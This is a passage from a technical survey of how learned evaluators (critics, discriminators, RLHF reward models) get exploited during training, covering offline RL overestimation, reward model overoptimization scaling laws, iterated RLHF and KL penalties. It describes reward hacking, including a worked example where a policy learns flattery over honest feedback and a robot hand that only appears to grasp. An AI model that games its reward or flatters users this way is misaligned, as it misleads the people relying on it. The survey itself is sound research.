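Something similar to the runaway policy happens in a full-sized GAN. Metz, Poole and colleagues point out in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) that the best generator for a fixed discriminator produces only one sample, the one the discriminator rates most likely to be real. If three kinds of face score 0.60, 0.59 and 0.50, a generator that produces them equally often averages 0.56, while one that repeats the top-scoring face gets 0.60. Every ordinary generator update partially collapses the generator's output towards that single sample.

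Updating the discriminator interrupts the collapse, because the discriminator learns to score the repeated sample lower and the generator moves elsewhere. According to Metz and colleagues, this cycle continues forever or converges depending on how fast the two networks change. They trained a GAN on data that formed eight clusters in a circle, and the generator moved from cluster to cluster without ever covering more than one at a time. When they instead computed the generator's gradient to account for how the discriminator would respond over its next ten updates, the generator quickly spread over all eight clusters.

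A policy trained on a fixed critic also collapses, onto the highest-scoring action. This is not necessarily a fault, since Pfau and Vinyals note that the optimal policy in a fully observable task is deterministic, whereas a GAN's generator has to reproduce the variety in the data. The collapse hurts an actor-critic policy only if the critic overestimates that action's value.

Participants in an online discussion of AI alignment predicted that new data would correct the evaluator's errors before the policy exploited them. They expected a generator to start producing strange, inhuman faces if its discriminator stopped training, and an actor to find behaviour that "hacks" its critic if the critic stopped receiving labels. They gave no experimental evidence, but offline reinforcement learning provides a close test.

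### Critics that never see their own policy's results

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, trained DDPG agents on the Hopper robot without letting them act. Each agent learned from data that another DDPG agent had collected, in one of three ways:

- **Final buffer:** everything an agent experienced in a million steps of training, with a lot of random noise in its actions to make the data diverse.
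- **Concurrent:** the data of an agent that was learning at the same time, so that both agents trained on the same dataset.
- **Imitation:** a million steps from a fully trained agent.

In all three settings, the passive agents, which could not act, did significantly worse than the active agents that collected the data. In the concurrent setting, the gap was large in every trial, and the passive agent's value estimates diverged while the active agent's stayed stable. With the expert data, the passive agent quickly learned to take non-expert actions that its critic overrated. Fujimoto and colleagues argue that an agent collecting its own data would have tried such actions and corrected their values, but that with a fixed dataset the error "will never be corrected".

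The concurrent setting is a good control because the two agents share an algorithm and a dataset, and differ only in their initial weights and in whose actions produced the data. But that data stays close to the active agent's actions, so narrow coverage could explain the failure as well as a lack of correction could. Value estimates were also highly unstable when training used the diverse final buffer, which makes narrow coverage a less likely explanation.

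The researchers' remedy, BCQ, adds no new data. It trains a generative model of the recorded actions, draws several actions from it, adjusts each by at most $\Phi$ and takes the one with the highest score. BCQ matched or beat the data-collecting policy on every task. On the expert data, its performance clearly fell as $\Phi$ increased, which let the policy move further from the recorded actions. Keeping a policy close to the recorded actions can thus stop it from exploiting the evaluator's errors even when nothing corrects them. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found the same weakness in existing algorithms on Atari games. When trained on one policy's data, they did worse than that policy.

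In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) extended the concurrent design to 57 Atari games. They used deep Q-networks, which have no separate policy network and take the highest-scoring action. An active network played each game, and a passive network with different initial weights trained on the same batches in the same order. The passive network generally failed to learn from data that was enough for the active one. After 100 million steps, the two networks preferred different actions in over 75% of states on average.

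The passive network strongly overestimated some values in only about 12 of the 57 games, so such overestimates are not the usual cause of failure. A small error is enough to cause failure if it changes which action ranks highest.

In a stricter version, the passive network started as an exact copy of a trained active network. The active network then stopped learning and only generated data. The copy played near-optimally at first, but its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. The table shows the results of changing other parts of the two designs.

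| Change | Effect on the passive network |
|---|---|
| The active network supplied all the training targets | No overestimation, but most of the performance gap remained |
| The copy trained on observed returns, without bootstrapping | Its error on the recorded data fell, but its play still collapsed |
| The active network took more random actions | Smaller gap |
| The passive network had a larger replay buffer | Slower decline |
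| The passive network made more updates on the same data | Worse performance |
| 10–20% of the data came from the passive network's own play | Much smaller gap |
| 50% of the data came from its own play | No gap |

The experiment with observed returns is directly relevant to the claim that critics "fitted to real returns" avoid adversarial dynamics. Its critics were fitted only to observed returns and predicted them well, but they misjudged actions that were rare in the data, and their policies chose some of those actions.

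The gap between the active and passive networks disappeared when half of the data came from the passive network's own play. It only narrowed when the active network took more random actions, but this still suggests that coverage matters even when another network collects the data. Missing corrective data and poor coverage overlap as explanations, because a policy without corrective data lacks coverage of exactly the actions it now prefers. To separate them, an experiment would have to compare data on those actions with the same amount of data on other actions.

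### Replay data that lags behind the policy

Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024), in *MAD-TD*, made that comparison in agents that could collect new data. Even these agents train mostly on old actions, because their replay buffers contain the experience of earlier policies. The researchers trained TD3 to make a simulated dog walk and set aside about 5% of its experience as a validation set. They periodically reset the simulator to states from this set, took the current policy's action and calculated the critic's loss on the true outcome.

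The critic's loss was higher on the current policy's actions than on the recorded actions in the validation set, even with only one update per environment step. Overestimation grew when the agent made 8 or 16 updates per step. New data prevented complete divergence, but severe early overestimation took a long time to fade. The loss compares the critic's prediction with the reward from one real step plus its own prediction for the next step, so it can miss errors that both predictions share.

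The researchers then replaced 5% of each training batch with data from a learned model of the environment that predicted the outcome of the current policy's action. The critic's loss on the policy's actions fell to the level of its validation loss, and the early overestimation disappeared. On the dog tasks, performance improved or stayed stable with more updates per step. Without the model's data, it had stagnated or fallen.

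When the model instead generated the same amount of data for random actions, performance dropped to about the same level as with no model data. So a small amount of data helped, but only when it covered the actions the policy currently preferred. The evidence is slightly indirect because the data came from the model's predictions rather than real outcomes, and smaller, less capable models helped less.

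Voelcker and colleagues say the policy conducts a "quasi adversarial search for overestimated values". They write "quasi" because the policy, unlike an attacker on an image classifier, does not have to stay near a recorded example. Their results support the adversarial view of how critics fail, but also show that a modest amount of well-placed data can correct overestimates as fast as the policy finds them.

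### Targets that carry errors forward

Data on the policy's own actions corrects a critic reliably only if the training targets are right. Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) call this correction "corrective feedback" in *DisCor*. They measured it in small tasks by checking whether the critic's error decreased in the states the policy visited most.

In frequently visited states, the evaluator's error fell until training converged when the targets were true values, but rose for long periods when the targets were bootstrapped. Missing data cannot explain the difference, because the researchers gave the algorithm every possible transition and varied only how much weight each one received.

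New data may not correct a critic's errors before the policy exploits them. One example is a task shaped like a tree, in which every episode starts at the root and ends at one of four leaves, where the reward is. Each leaf appears in only some episodes. If the critic is wrong about a leaf, the error enters the targets of the states above it, and more visits to the root only fit the root's value more closely to a wrong target. Because the network shares features between states, such an update can also spoil values that were already correct.

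Kumar and colleagues prove that this can make learning very slow. In a family of tasks with $2^H$ states, training needs at least on the order of $\gamma^{-H}$ updates, even if the critic can represent the right answer almost perfectly. At $H = 50$ this factor is 194 for $\gamma = 0.9$ but 1.7 for $\gamma = 0.99$, so the bound is severe only when later rewards count for much less than earlier ones. Their remedy gives less weight to data whose targets are probably wrong. On several robot manipulation tasks its final success rate was 50% higher than SAC's, which suggests that faulty targets matter in larger tasks too.

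Bootstrapping can also hide the problem from developers. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) trained a critic for a language model and tracked its explained variance:

$$EV = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(\text{target} - \text{prediction})}{\text{Var}(\text{target})}$$

The critic's explained variance quickly approached 1, which normally indicates a close fit, but the policy's training remained unstable. The critic's targets used $\lambda = 0.99$, whereas $\lambda = 1$ would use only observed rewards. At a token 1,000 steps before the end of an answer, the final reward therefore has a weight of about 0.00004 in the target, and the critic's own predictions supply the rest. Training the critic on the final reward alone made the policy's training more stable. Explained variance also misses constant errors, so a critic that overestimates every target by exactly 10 still scores 1.

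Critics trained on real robots make a related error. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) examined HIL-SERL, a training method in which a person can take over when the robot goes wrong. Over 20 successful episodes with such interventions, the critic's values consistently exceeded the observed returns. The paper proposes that bootstrapping passes the reward for success back to mistakes the robot made before the person stepped in. The comparison may understate the error, because the robot would probably have earned less without help.

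### Taking an offline critic online

Fine-tuning an offline policy with new experience lets researchers observe correction, because the critic already has errors when the new data starts to arrive. Wang, White and White (2025), in *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, trained policies offline with InAC, which restricts the policy to recorded actions, and then continued training with SAC, which has no such restriction. They tested three simulated robots, with 15 runs for each condition.

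On two of the robots, every policy fell to near-random performance before recovering. On the third, HalfCheetah, the policies that started out best lost much of their performance. All the policies eventually did better than SAC trained from scratch, so the new data corrected the critics, but only after the policies had acted on the errors.

Wang and colleagues also found that after 10,000 updates with SAC, policies had shifted towards actions that the original critic scored highly but the offline policy had avoided. Policies that continued with InAC generally did not shift this way. They largely avoided the drop in performance, but in some tasks they improved much less than SAC.

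The researchers suggest that unfamiliar states cause part of the problem. An action may lead to a state that is missing from the records and has an arbitrarily high estimated value. The first visit raises the action's value through bootstrapping, and the policy keeps returning until repeated visits bring the estimate down. If each visit removes 10% of an overestimate of 10, it takes 22 visits to bring it below 1.

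Underestimates can last much longer than overestimates. Suppose a policy always takes the highest-scoring action and the critic correctly scores action A at 1. If action B is worth 2 but scores 3, the policy tries it and one trial reveals the error. If B scores 0, the policy never tries it, so the error remains. *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only* (2025) found that initially pessimistic critics, such as those from conservative Q-learning, still gave estimates that were too low outside the original data after 500,000 steps of fine-tuning.

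Training on new data can also make the critic less accurate on earlier data. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces failed fine-tuning to rapidly growing errors on the original offline data, together with diverging value estimates.

### Comparing the two rates

These results suggest a measurable criterion: whether the policy finds overestimates faster than new labels remove them. In a one-step task, let $e_n(a) = Q_n(a) - R(a)$ be the critic's error after round $n$ of training, and let $b_n$ be its average over the current policy's actions. If the policy updates before the critic in each round, the change in $b_n$ splits exactly into two parts:

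$$b_{n+1} - b_n = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{n+1}}[e_n] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_n}[e_n]}_{\text{the policy moves}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{n+1}}[e_{n+1} - e_n]}_{\text{the critic learns}}$$

For the earlier critic $Q(a) = 3a$, moving the policy from $a = 1$ to $a = 1.5$ raises the overestimate from 0 to 0.75. Correction keeps pace with the policy if training on new returns then reduces the overestimate by at least 0.75.

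If the policy adds a constant amount $g$ of overestimation per round and new labels remove a fraction $c$ of the total, the overestimate settles at $g(1-c)/c$. With $g = 0.75$ this gives:

| Share of the error removed per round | Lasting overestimate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 6.75 |
| 0% (frozen evaluator) | Grows by 0.75 every round |

More updates per environment step let the policy change more for each new label, which is consistent with the growing overestimation that Voelcker and colleagues observed. $g$ also depends on how strongly the policy responds to scores, which Dong and colleagues call $\beta$.

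A developer with a simulator can measure the critic's errors after the policy's update, and again after the critic's, by returning to saved states and comparing the critic's scores with simulated returns. In tasks with many steps, each simulation must run to the end of the episode under the current policy, because a one-step comparison can miss errors the critic inherited from its own estimates of later states. The true values in these tasks also change with the policy, so the developer must estimate them again after each policy update.

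The same trade-off appears in the error bound of *Fast Regularized Policy Mirror Descent with One-Step TD Updates* (2026), which includes a tracking bias proportional to the policy's step size. Halving a small step halves this bias but nearly doubles the number of updates needed to reduce the initial error by the same amount. The critic's step size and the data's coverage determine how fast the critic can follow the policy. *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025) bounds the gradient error in terms of how far the policy has moved from the one for which the critic was evaluated.

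Developers can slow whichever network is ahead. Pfau and Vinyals describe freezing the actor or the critic when the critic's error against its bootstrapped target crosses a threshold, although a critic can match that target and still be wrong about returns. Wang and colleagues instead limit the new policy's control, keeping the offline policy in use and handing over more decisions only as the new policy's measured performance allows. This greatly reduced the drop in performance while still allowing fast learning.

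The criterion has to hold throughout training if failures along the way are harmful. In the fine-tuning experiments, new labels eventually corrected the evaluator's errors, but Wang and colleagues give the example of a hospital's heating and cooling system, where patients would have to live with the policy's mistakes until that happened.

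## Whether RLHF reward models resemble critics or discriminators

A critic in a game or a simulated robot task can learn from a true reward whenever the policy tries something new. In RLHF, the algorithm uses a reward model's score for each answer instead of a reward from an environment, so the reward model's errors become part of the task that the policy learns.

### Two evaluators in one pipeline

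In the standard pipeline, developers fine-tune a language model on example answers, fit a reward model to human comparisons of its answers, and usually freeze the reward model. They then train the policy, which starts as the fine-tuned language model, on the reward model's scores. They often use proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm that discourages large changes to the policy in any one update.

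PPO trains another evaluator, the value network, alongside the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes this network as a baseline. It is an ordinary critic, except that the returns it learns to predict come from the reward model.

Suppose the reward model's score is the true reward plus an error, $r(x,y) = R(x,y) + e(x,y)$. A perfect value network predicts the average score for the prompt, so the policy learns from

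$$r(x,y) - V(x) = \left(R(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[R]\right) + \left(e(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[e]\right)$$

Subtracting the prediction removes any error that all answers to the prompt share. Differences in error between answers remain, and they help determine which answers become more likely.

For example, a user asks for feedback on a weak business plan. The policy gives honest feedback half the time and flattery the other half, and the reward model overrates flattery.

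| Answer | True reward | Reward model's score | Score minus a perfect value prediction (1.5) | True reward minus its average (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Flattering | 0 | 2 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The value network predicts the reward model's scores without error, yet training pushes the policy in exactly the wrong direction. Training the value network further cannot correct this, because its data contains no true rewards. A very inaccurate value network would push the policy in the same direction on average, but with more noise. Goyal and colleagues' text generator had the same structure, with a critic that predicted a discriminator's scores. Whether RLHF behaves like actor-critic learning therefore depends mainly on the reward model, even though developers call the value network the critic.

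### Pipelines without a value network

Some current pipelines have no value network. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. With $G$ answers and scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the number that multiplies the update for answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

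The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that DeepSeek also used GRPO for a general-purpose model. The main reason is that GRPO saves memory and compute by not needing a value network, which is typically about as large as the policy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that researchers have not established how best to train a value function from a language model.

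Removing the value network does not correct the reward model's errors. In the business plan example, GRPO would still favour flattery. Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify a small error. If two equally good answers score 1.00 and 1.01, their values of $A_i$ are −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 0 and 10.

Other pipelines replace the reward model instead. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes GRPO with a verifier, a program that gives a reward of 1 if an answer matches the reference solution and 0 otherwise, so the system has no learned evaluator. Many tasks have no reference solution, though, and *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026) notes that some recent pipelines score the whole response with a generative reward model, itself a language model.

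### The case for comparing a reward model to a critic

A reward model resembles a critic in what its labels mean. People who prefer clear answers to confusing ones will still prefer them after the policy has learned to write clearly. Because the labels depend on the answers themselves, the policy can get better labels by improving its answers, which a GAN's generator cannot do.

The choice between comparisons and regression can affect how well a reward predictor works, but it doesn't change the predictor's role. Christiano and colleagues also trained a reward predictor by regression on the true total reward of each clip, which is close to how a critic learns. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

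The analogy between reward models and critics is weak in two ways. Human labels are expensive, so a reward model gets far fewer of them than a critic gets rewards. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. People can also be fooled, whereas an observed return is correct by definition. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) cites a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback and learned to look as if it were grasping a ball without actually grasping it. A reward model that predicted those human judgments perfectly would still have rewarded this behavior.

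### The case for comparing it to a discriminator

A reward model learns from contrasts between outputs, as a discriminator does, and a change in the labels alone can turn it into one. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, made this change in order to train smaller language models to imitate GPT-5-Chat. Their evaluator $D$ has the usual reward-model loss, but the teacher's answer $y_T$ is always the chosen one and the current student's answer $y_S$ is always the rejected one:

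$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(D(y_T) - D(y_S)\right)\right]$$

With $p_T$ and $p_S$ for the teacher's and student's probabilities of producing an answer, the best evaluator for a fixed student is

$$D^*(y) = \log \frac{p_T(y)}{p_S(y)} + \text{constant}$$

This is also the raw score of the best GAN discriminator, up to the constant. If a pair contains answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, the odds that $y_1$ came from the teacher are $p_T(y_1)\,p_S(y_2)$ to $p_T(y_2)\,p_S(y_1)$. The difference between the two answers' scores is the logarithm of those odds.

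To compare the two kinds of label, suppose every answer is either concise or rambling, people prefer the concise one in 75% of comparisons, and 80% of the teacher's answers are concise. The table shows how much higher the correct score is for a concise answer than for a rambling one.

| Share of the student's answers that are concise | Human comparisons | Teacher always chosen, student always rejected |
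|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.10 | 2.77 |
| 80% | 1.10 | 0 |
| 95% | 1.10 | −1.56 |

The human column stays the same as the student changes because it depends only on what people prefer. The scores in the right-hand column fall to zero when the student matches the teacher, and they penalize concise answers when the student produces too many of them. Ordinary RLHF data doesn't behave this way, because a person decides which answer is better. A dataset could fall in between if it also contained pairs in which an expert's answer was automatically labeled better than the policy's.

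The method works well for imitation. With GPT-4o as the judge, a 14-billion-parameter student improved from 50.0 to 52.1 on the main test set. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers reached 50.6, and the teacher scored 51.7. These scores may be slightly inflated, because Chi and colleagues chose the version of each model with the highest GPT-4o score among those with answers of acceptable length.

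In one experiment, researchers trained a discriminator on a student's answers, froze it and then used it as a reward model. After about 300 steps, the student wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. When the discriminator kept training, this did not happen over thousands of steps. Once frozen, the discriminator could neither correct its errors nor respond to the student, so the origin of its labels no longer mattered. The same is true of a frozen reward model, which is the argument for saying that it resembles neither a critic nor a discriminator that is still being trained.

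### Early feedback against continuing feedback

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues provided early evidence about freezing the reward model. They tested their standard method, which collected comparisons throughout training, against a version that collected them all at the beginning. They ran both on simulated robots, with 700 labels and five runs per task, and on Atari games, with 5,500 labels and generally three runs. The labels came from the true reward function, so human mistakes could not affect the result.

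The version with early labels performed poorly. Its reward predictor captured only part of the true reward, and the policy sometimes learned bizarre behaviour. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so they played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback during reinforcement learning instead of all at once beforehand.

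The experiment is a harsher test than freezing a reward model in a modern pipeline. The early clips came from a policy that had learned almost nothing, so the predictor was trained on hardly any competent play. Language models can already write good answers before RLHF begins, so a reward model trained on those answers covers more of what the policy will later produce. The experiment shows that early labels can be inadequate, but not how far a policy can safely train on a better reward model.

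### How the true reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured this distance for language models. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of them. They then optimised policies against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

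The experiments used two forms of optimisation, PPO and best-of-$n$ sampling. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers from the original policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's weights. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the same pattern, called overoptimisation, as typical of training on a fixed reward model.

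With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and original policies, these formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. In the reinforcement learning formula, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting value at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far from the original policy as the peak. Training past that point leaves the model with a lower gold score than it had before RLHF.

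Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They acknowledge that the reinforcement learning formula cannot hold very close to $d = 0$, where its slope becomes infinite.

Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so the gold score fell more slowly. Surprisingly, a larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with a similar gap between the proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the result suggests that the reward model's weaknesses mattered more than the policy's ability.

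The shape of the curve also bears on the dispute about statistical bias. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent random noise of equal variance, and both were normally distributed, an answer 2 points above average on the proxy would be expected to be 1 point above average on the gold model. Half of the apparent improvement would be noise, but the gold score would never fall. It falls only if the reward model's errors grow as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that has learned to favour longer answers because they tended to be better in its training data. The policy keeps lengthening its answers after the extra length has stopped helping.

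Such a curve can arise without a separate evaluator network. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers. Like standard RLHF, these methods rely on a fixed set of comparisons.

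### How much optimisation a set of comparisons can support

The older work left open how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for an idealised case in which the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average improvement over the original policy satisfies

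$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The limit combines two arguments. First, a policy that stays close to the original cannot put much extra probability on the best answers, which gives the bound $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Second, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and choosing among the rest brings no improvement on average because nobody knows anything about them. The policy can at most pick the best relevant answer that people compared, and the best of $n$ normal draws exceeds the mean by no more than about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$.

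If 1% of answers are relevant to a prompt, 600 comparisons allow an improvement of at most $2.3\sigma$, and 300,000 comparisons allow at most $4.2\sigma$, so 500 times as much data less than doubles the limit. The limit applies to every way of using the comparisons, including methods that never exploit an error. Past a certain KL divergence, further optimisation cannot raise the limit but can still push the policy towards errors.

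Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score achievable with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so these results cannot distinguish the two logarithmic forms, though $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit the larger proxies better. The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

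These experiments used best-of-$n$ sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, with no policy training and no human labels. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a far larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so the useful KL limit for PPO may be much higher than the formula suggests.

### Refitting the reward model to fresh comparisons

In iterated RLHF, developers collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers, refit the reward model and train the policy again. The new comparisons correct the reward model as data from the environment corrects a critic, but they arrive in batches.

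Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. They assumed that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant and that $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$. The total is then

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

so refitting adds $\beta d \log k$. For a fixed total distance, moving from one round to two adds $0.69\,\beta d$, the third round adds $0.41\,\beta d$ and the fourth adds $0.29\,\beta d$.

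Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the procedure over four rounds. Their policy had 410 million parameters, the main proxy had 70 million, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters again supplied the labels. In each round they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions and trained the policy with PPO for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly all conditions with eight random seeds.

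In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 and became negative. When each round restarted from the original policy, the gold score stayed positive by the fourth round, even at high divergences. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

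These results favour the comparison with a critic, because refitting moved the reward model closer to a fixed standard. GAN training instead turns the discriminator against whatever the generator currently produces, so the generator's target keeps changing. Old comparisons also stayed useful, and reward models trained on the comparisons from all rounds did best. Pfau and Vinyals, by contrast, could not get their GANs to work with stored images from earlier generators. The combined dataset's larger size could by itself explain its advantage, but a mixture of old and new comparisons no larger than a single round's data also did slightly better than the newest comparisons alone.

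Even with fresh labels, training overoptimised again in the second round when each round continued from the previous round's policy, and the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, meaning the policy's answers had become too uniform. A reward model can learn to score such answers low, but training cannot easily shift the policy towards other answers if it rarely produces them. Restarting from the original policy avoided the problem but discarded what the policy had learned in earlier rounds.

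The failure also shows a weakness in Gao and colleagues' prediction. They assumed that each round adds to the distance already covered, which requires training to continue from the latest policy. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, that was the worst way to start a round. The formula would also predict an equal gain from each round instead of a plateau if every round ran to its own peak.

### What the KL penalty does

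Most RLHF pipelines also try to limit exploitation by penalising the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before RLHF. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason: a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. With $\tau$ for the penalty's strength, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r(x,y)\right] - \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

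PPO and GRPO can both optimise it. As *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) notes, the solution is an exponential tilt of the original model. Splitting the score into true reward and error gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{R(x,y)/\tau}\; e^{e(x,y)/\tau}$$

The error enters in the same way as the true reward, so the penalty cannot distinguish between them. It only weakens the policy's response to both. ($\tau$ is the reciprocal of the $\beta$ that Dong and colleagues use for how strongly a policy responds to scores.)

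The penalty works best against errors on answers that the reference policy almost never gives. If the reference gives an answer with a small probability $p$, and all other answers have the same score, the optimal policy gives that answer more than half the time only when its score is higher by more than about $\tau\log(1/p)$. For a one-in-a-million answer, that margin is $13.8\,\tau$. The table shows how often the optimal policy would give two kinds of answer that score higher than the rest but are no better.

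| Penalty strength $\tau$ | Reference probability of one in a million, overrated by 10 | Reference probability of 10%, overrated by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.015% | 23% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 86% |

A strong penalty for moving away from the reference policy almost eliminates rare answers such as nonsense that happens to score well. It does much less to reduce common faults like wordiness, because the policy can become wordier without moving far from the reference. It also suppresses rare answers that deserve their high scores. An excellent answer with a one-in-a-million probability and a true advantage of 10 would appear as rarely as the nonsense.

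Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At the same KL divergence, policies trained with the penalty had higher proxy scores than those trained without it, but their gold scores were the same. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

According to *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026), some recent methods that train on verifiable rewards omit the penalty so that the policy can change more. Without it, however, the optimal policy collapses onto a single output, like the best generator for a fixed discriminator.

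The tilt also appears in adversarial training. For a form of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning that compares whole sequences of behaviour, Yu and colleagues give the generator's loss as

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_q\left[R\right] - \mathcal{H}(q) + \log Z$$

where $q$ is the generator's distribution over behaviours, $\mathcal{H}(q)$ is its entropy and $Z$ is a constant from the generator's point of view. Minimising this gives $q \propto e^R$, which is the RLHF solution for $\tau = 1$ and a reference that treats all behaviours as equally likely. A policy can therefore face the same optimisation problem in RLHF and in adversarial training. The two methods differ in where the reward comes from and whether it keeps changing.

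### Image generators trained on a reward model's gradient

Pixel values, unlike text tokens, vary continuously, so developers can fine-tune an image generator by passing the reward model's gradient back into it, as GAN training does with the discriminator's gradient. But the reward model's labels come from human comparisons, and it usually stays frozen. Chi and colleagues' method for text trains the reward model as a GAN trains its discriminator, but does not pass the gradient back into the generator.

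| Arrangement | Labels | Updated while the policy learns? | Used as |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN for images | Provenance | Yes | Gradient |
| Chi and colleagues' method for text | Provenance | Yes | Score |
| Standard RLHF for text | Human comparisons | No | Score |
| Image generator tuned by gradients | Human comparisons | No | Gradient |

Gradients make small errors much easier to exploit. Suppose an image has a million pixel values and the reward model's slope is wrong by 0.0001 for each. Changing every value by 0.01 in the direction of the error raises the score by 1, although the change would be hard to see. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only 0.001.

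A real generator uses the same weights to produce all its images, so it cannot adjust every pixel independently, which rules out many such changes. It could still learn broader ones, such as a texture or colour scheme that the reward model overrates in every picture. In a GAN, the discriminator would soon learn to score such images lower. A frozen reward model keeps scoring them highly, so the developers have to notice the problem and stop training or collect new comparisons.

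## Whether updating the evaluator during language model training prevents exploitation

An evaluator that keeps learning from the policy's outputs can lower the inflated scores that a frozen reward model would keep giving, but only if its training labels mark the exploit as a fault. In 2025 and 2026, several teams tried such evaluators on language models, with labels that ranged from recording only where an output came from to recording whether it was correct.

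### A direct comparison with a frozen discriminator

Chi and colleagues ran the most direct test. Their student model exploited a frozen discriminator after about 300 steps but did not exploit one that kept training. In the frozen condition, the student first spent an epoch learning to reproduce the teacher's answers. The researchers then trained the discriminator on the student's answers for two epochs before freezing it. In their own method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), the student and discriminator trained side by side for a warm-up epoch before the student began to learn from the discriminator's scores.

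The frozen discriminator was trained for two epochs before the student optimised against it, compared with one in GAD, so too little training probably doesn't explain its failure. But it was trained on answers from only one version of the student. A discriminator trained against many versions before being frozen might have resisted exploitation for longer. The comparison also measured exploitation only by answer length, which would miss subtler faults.

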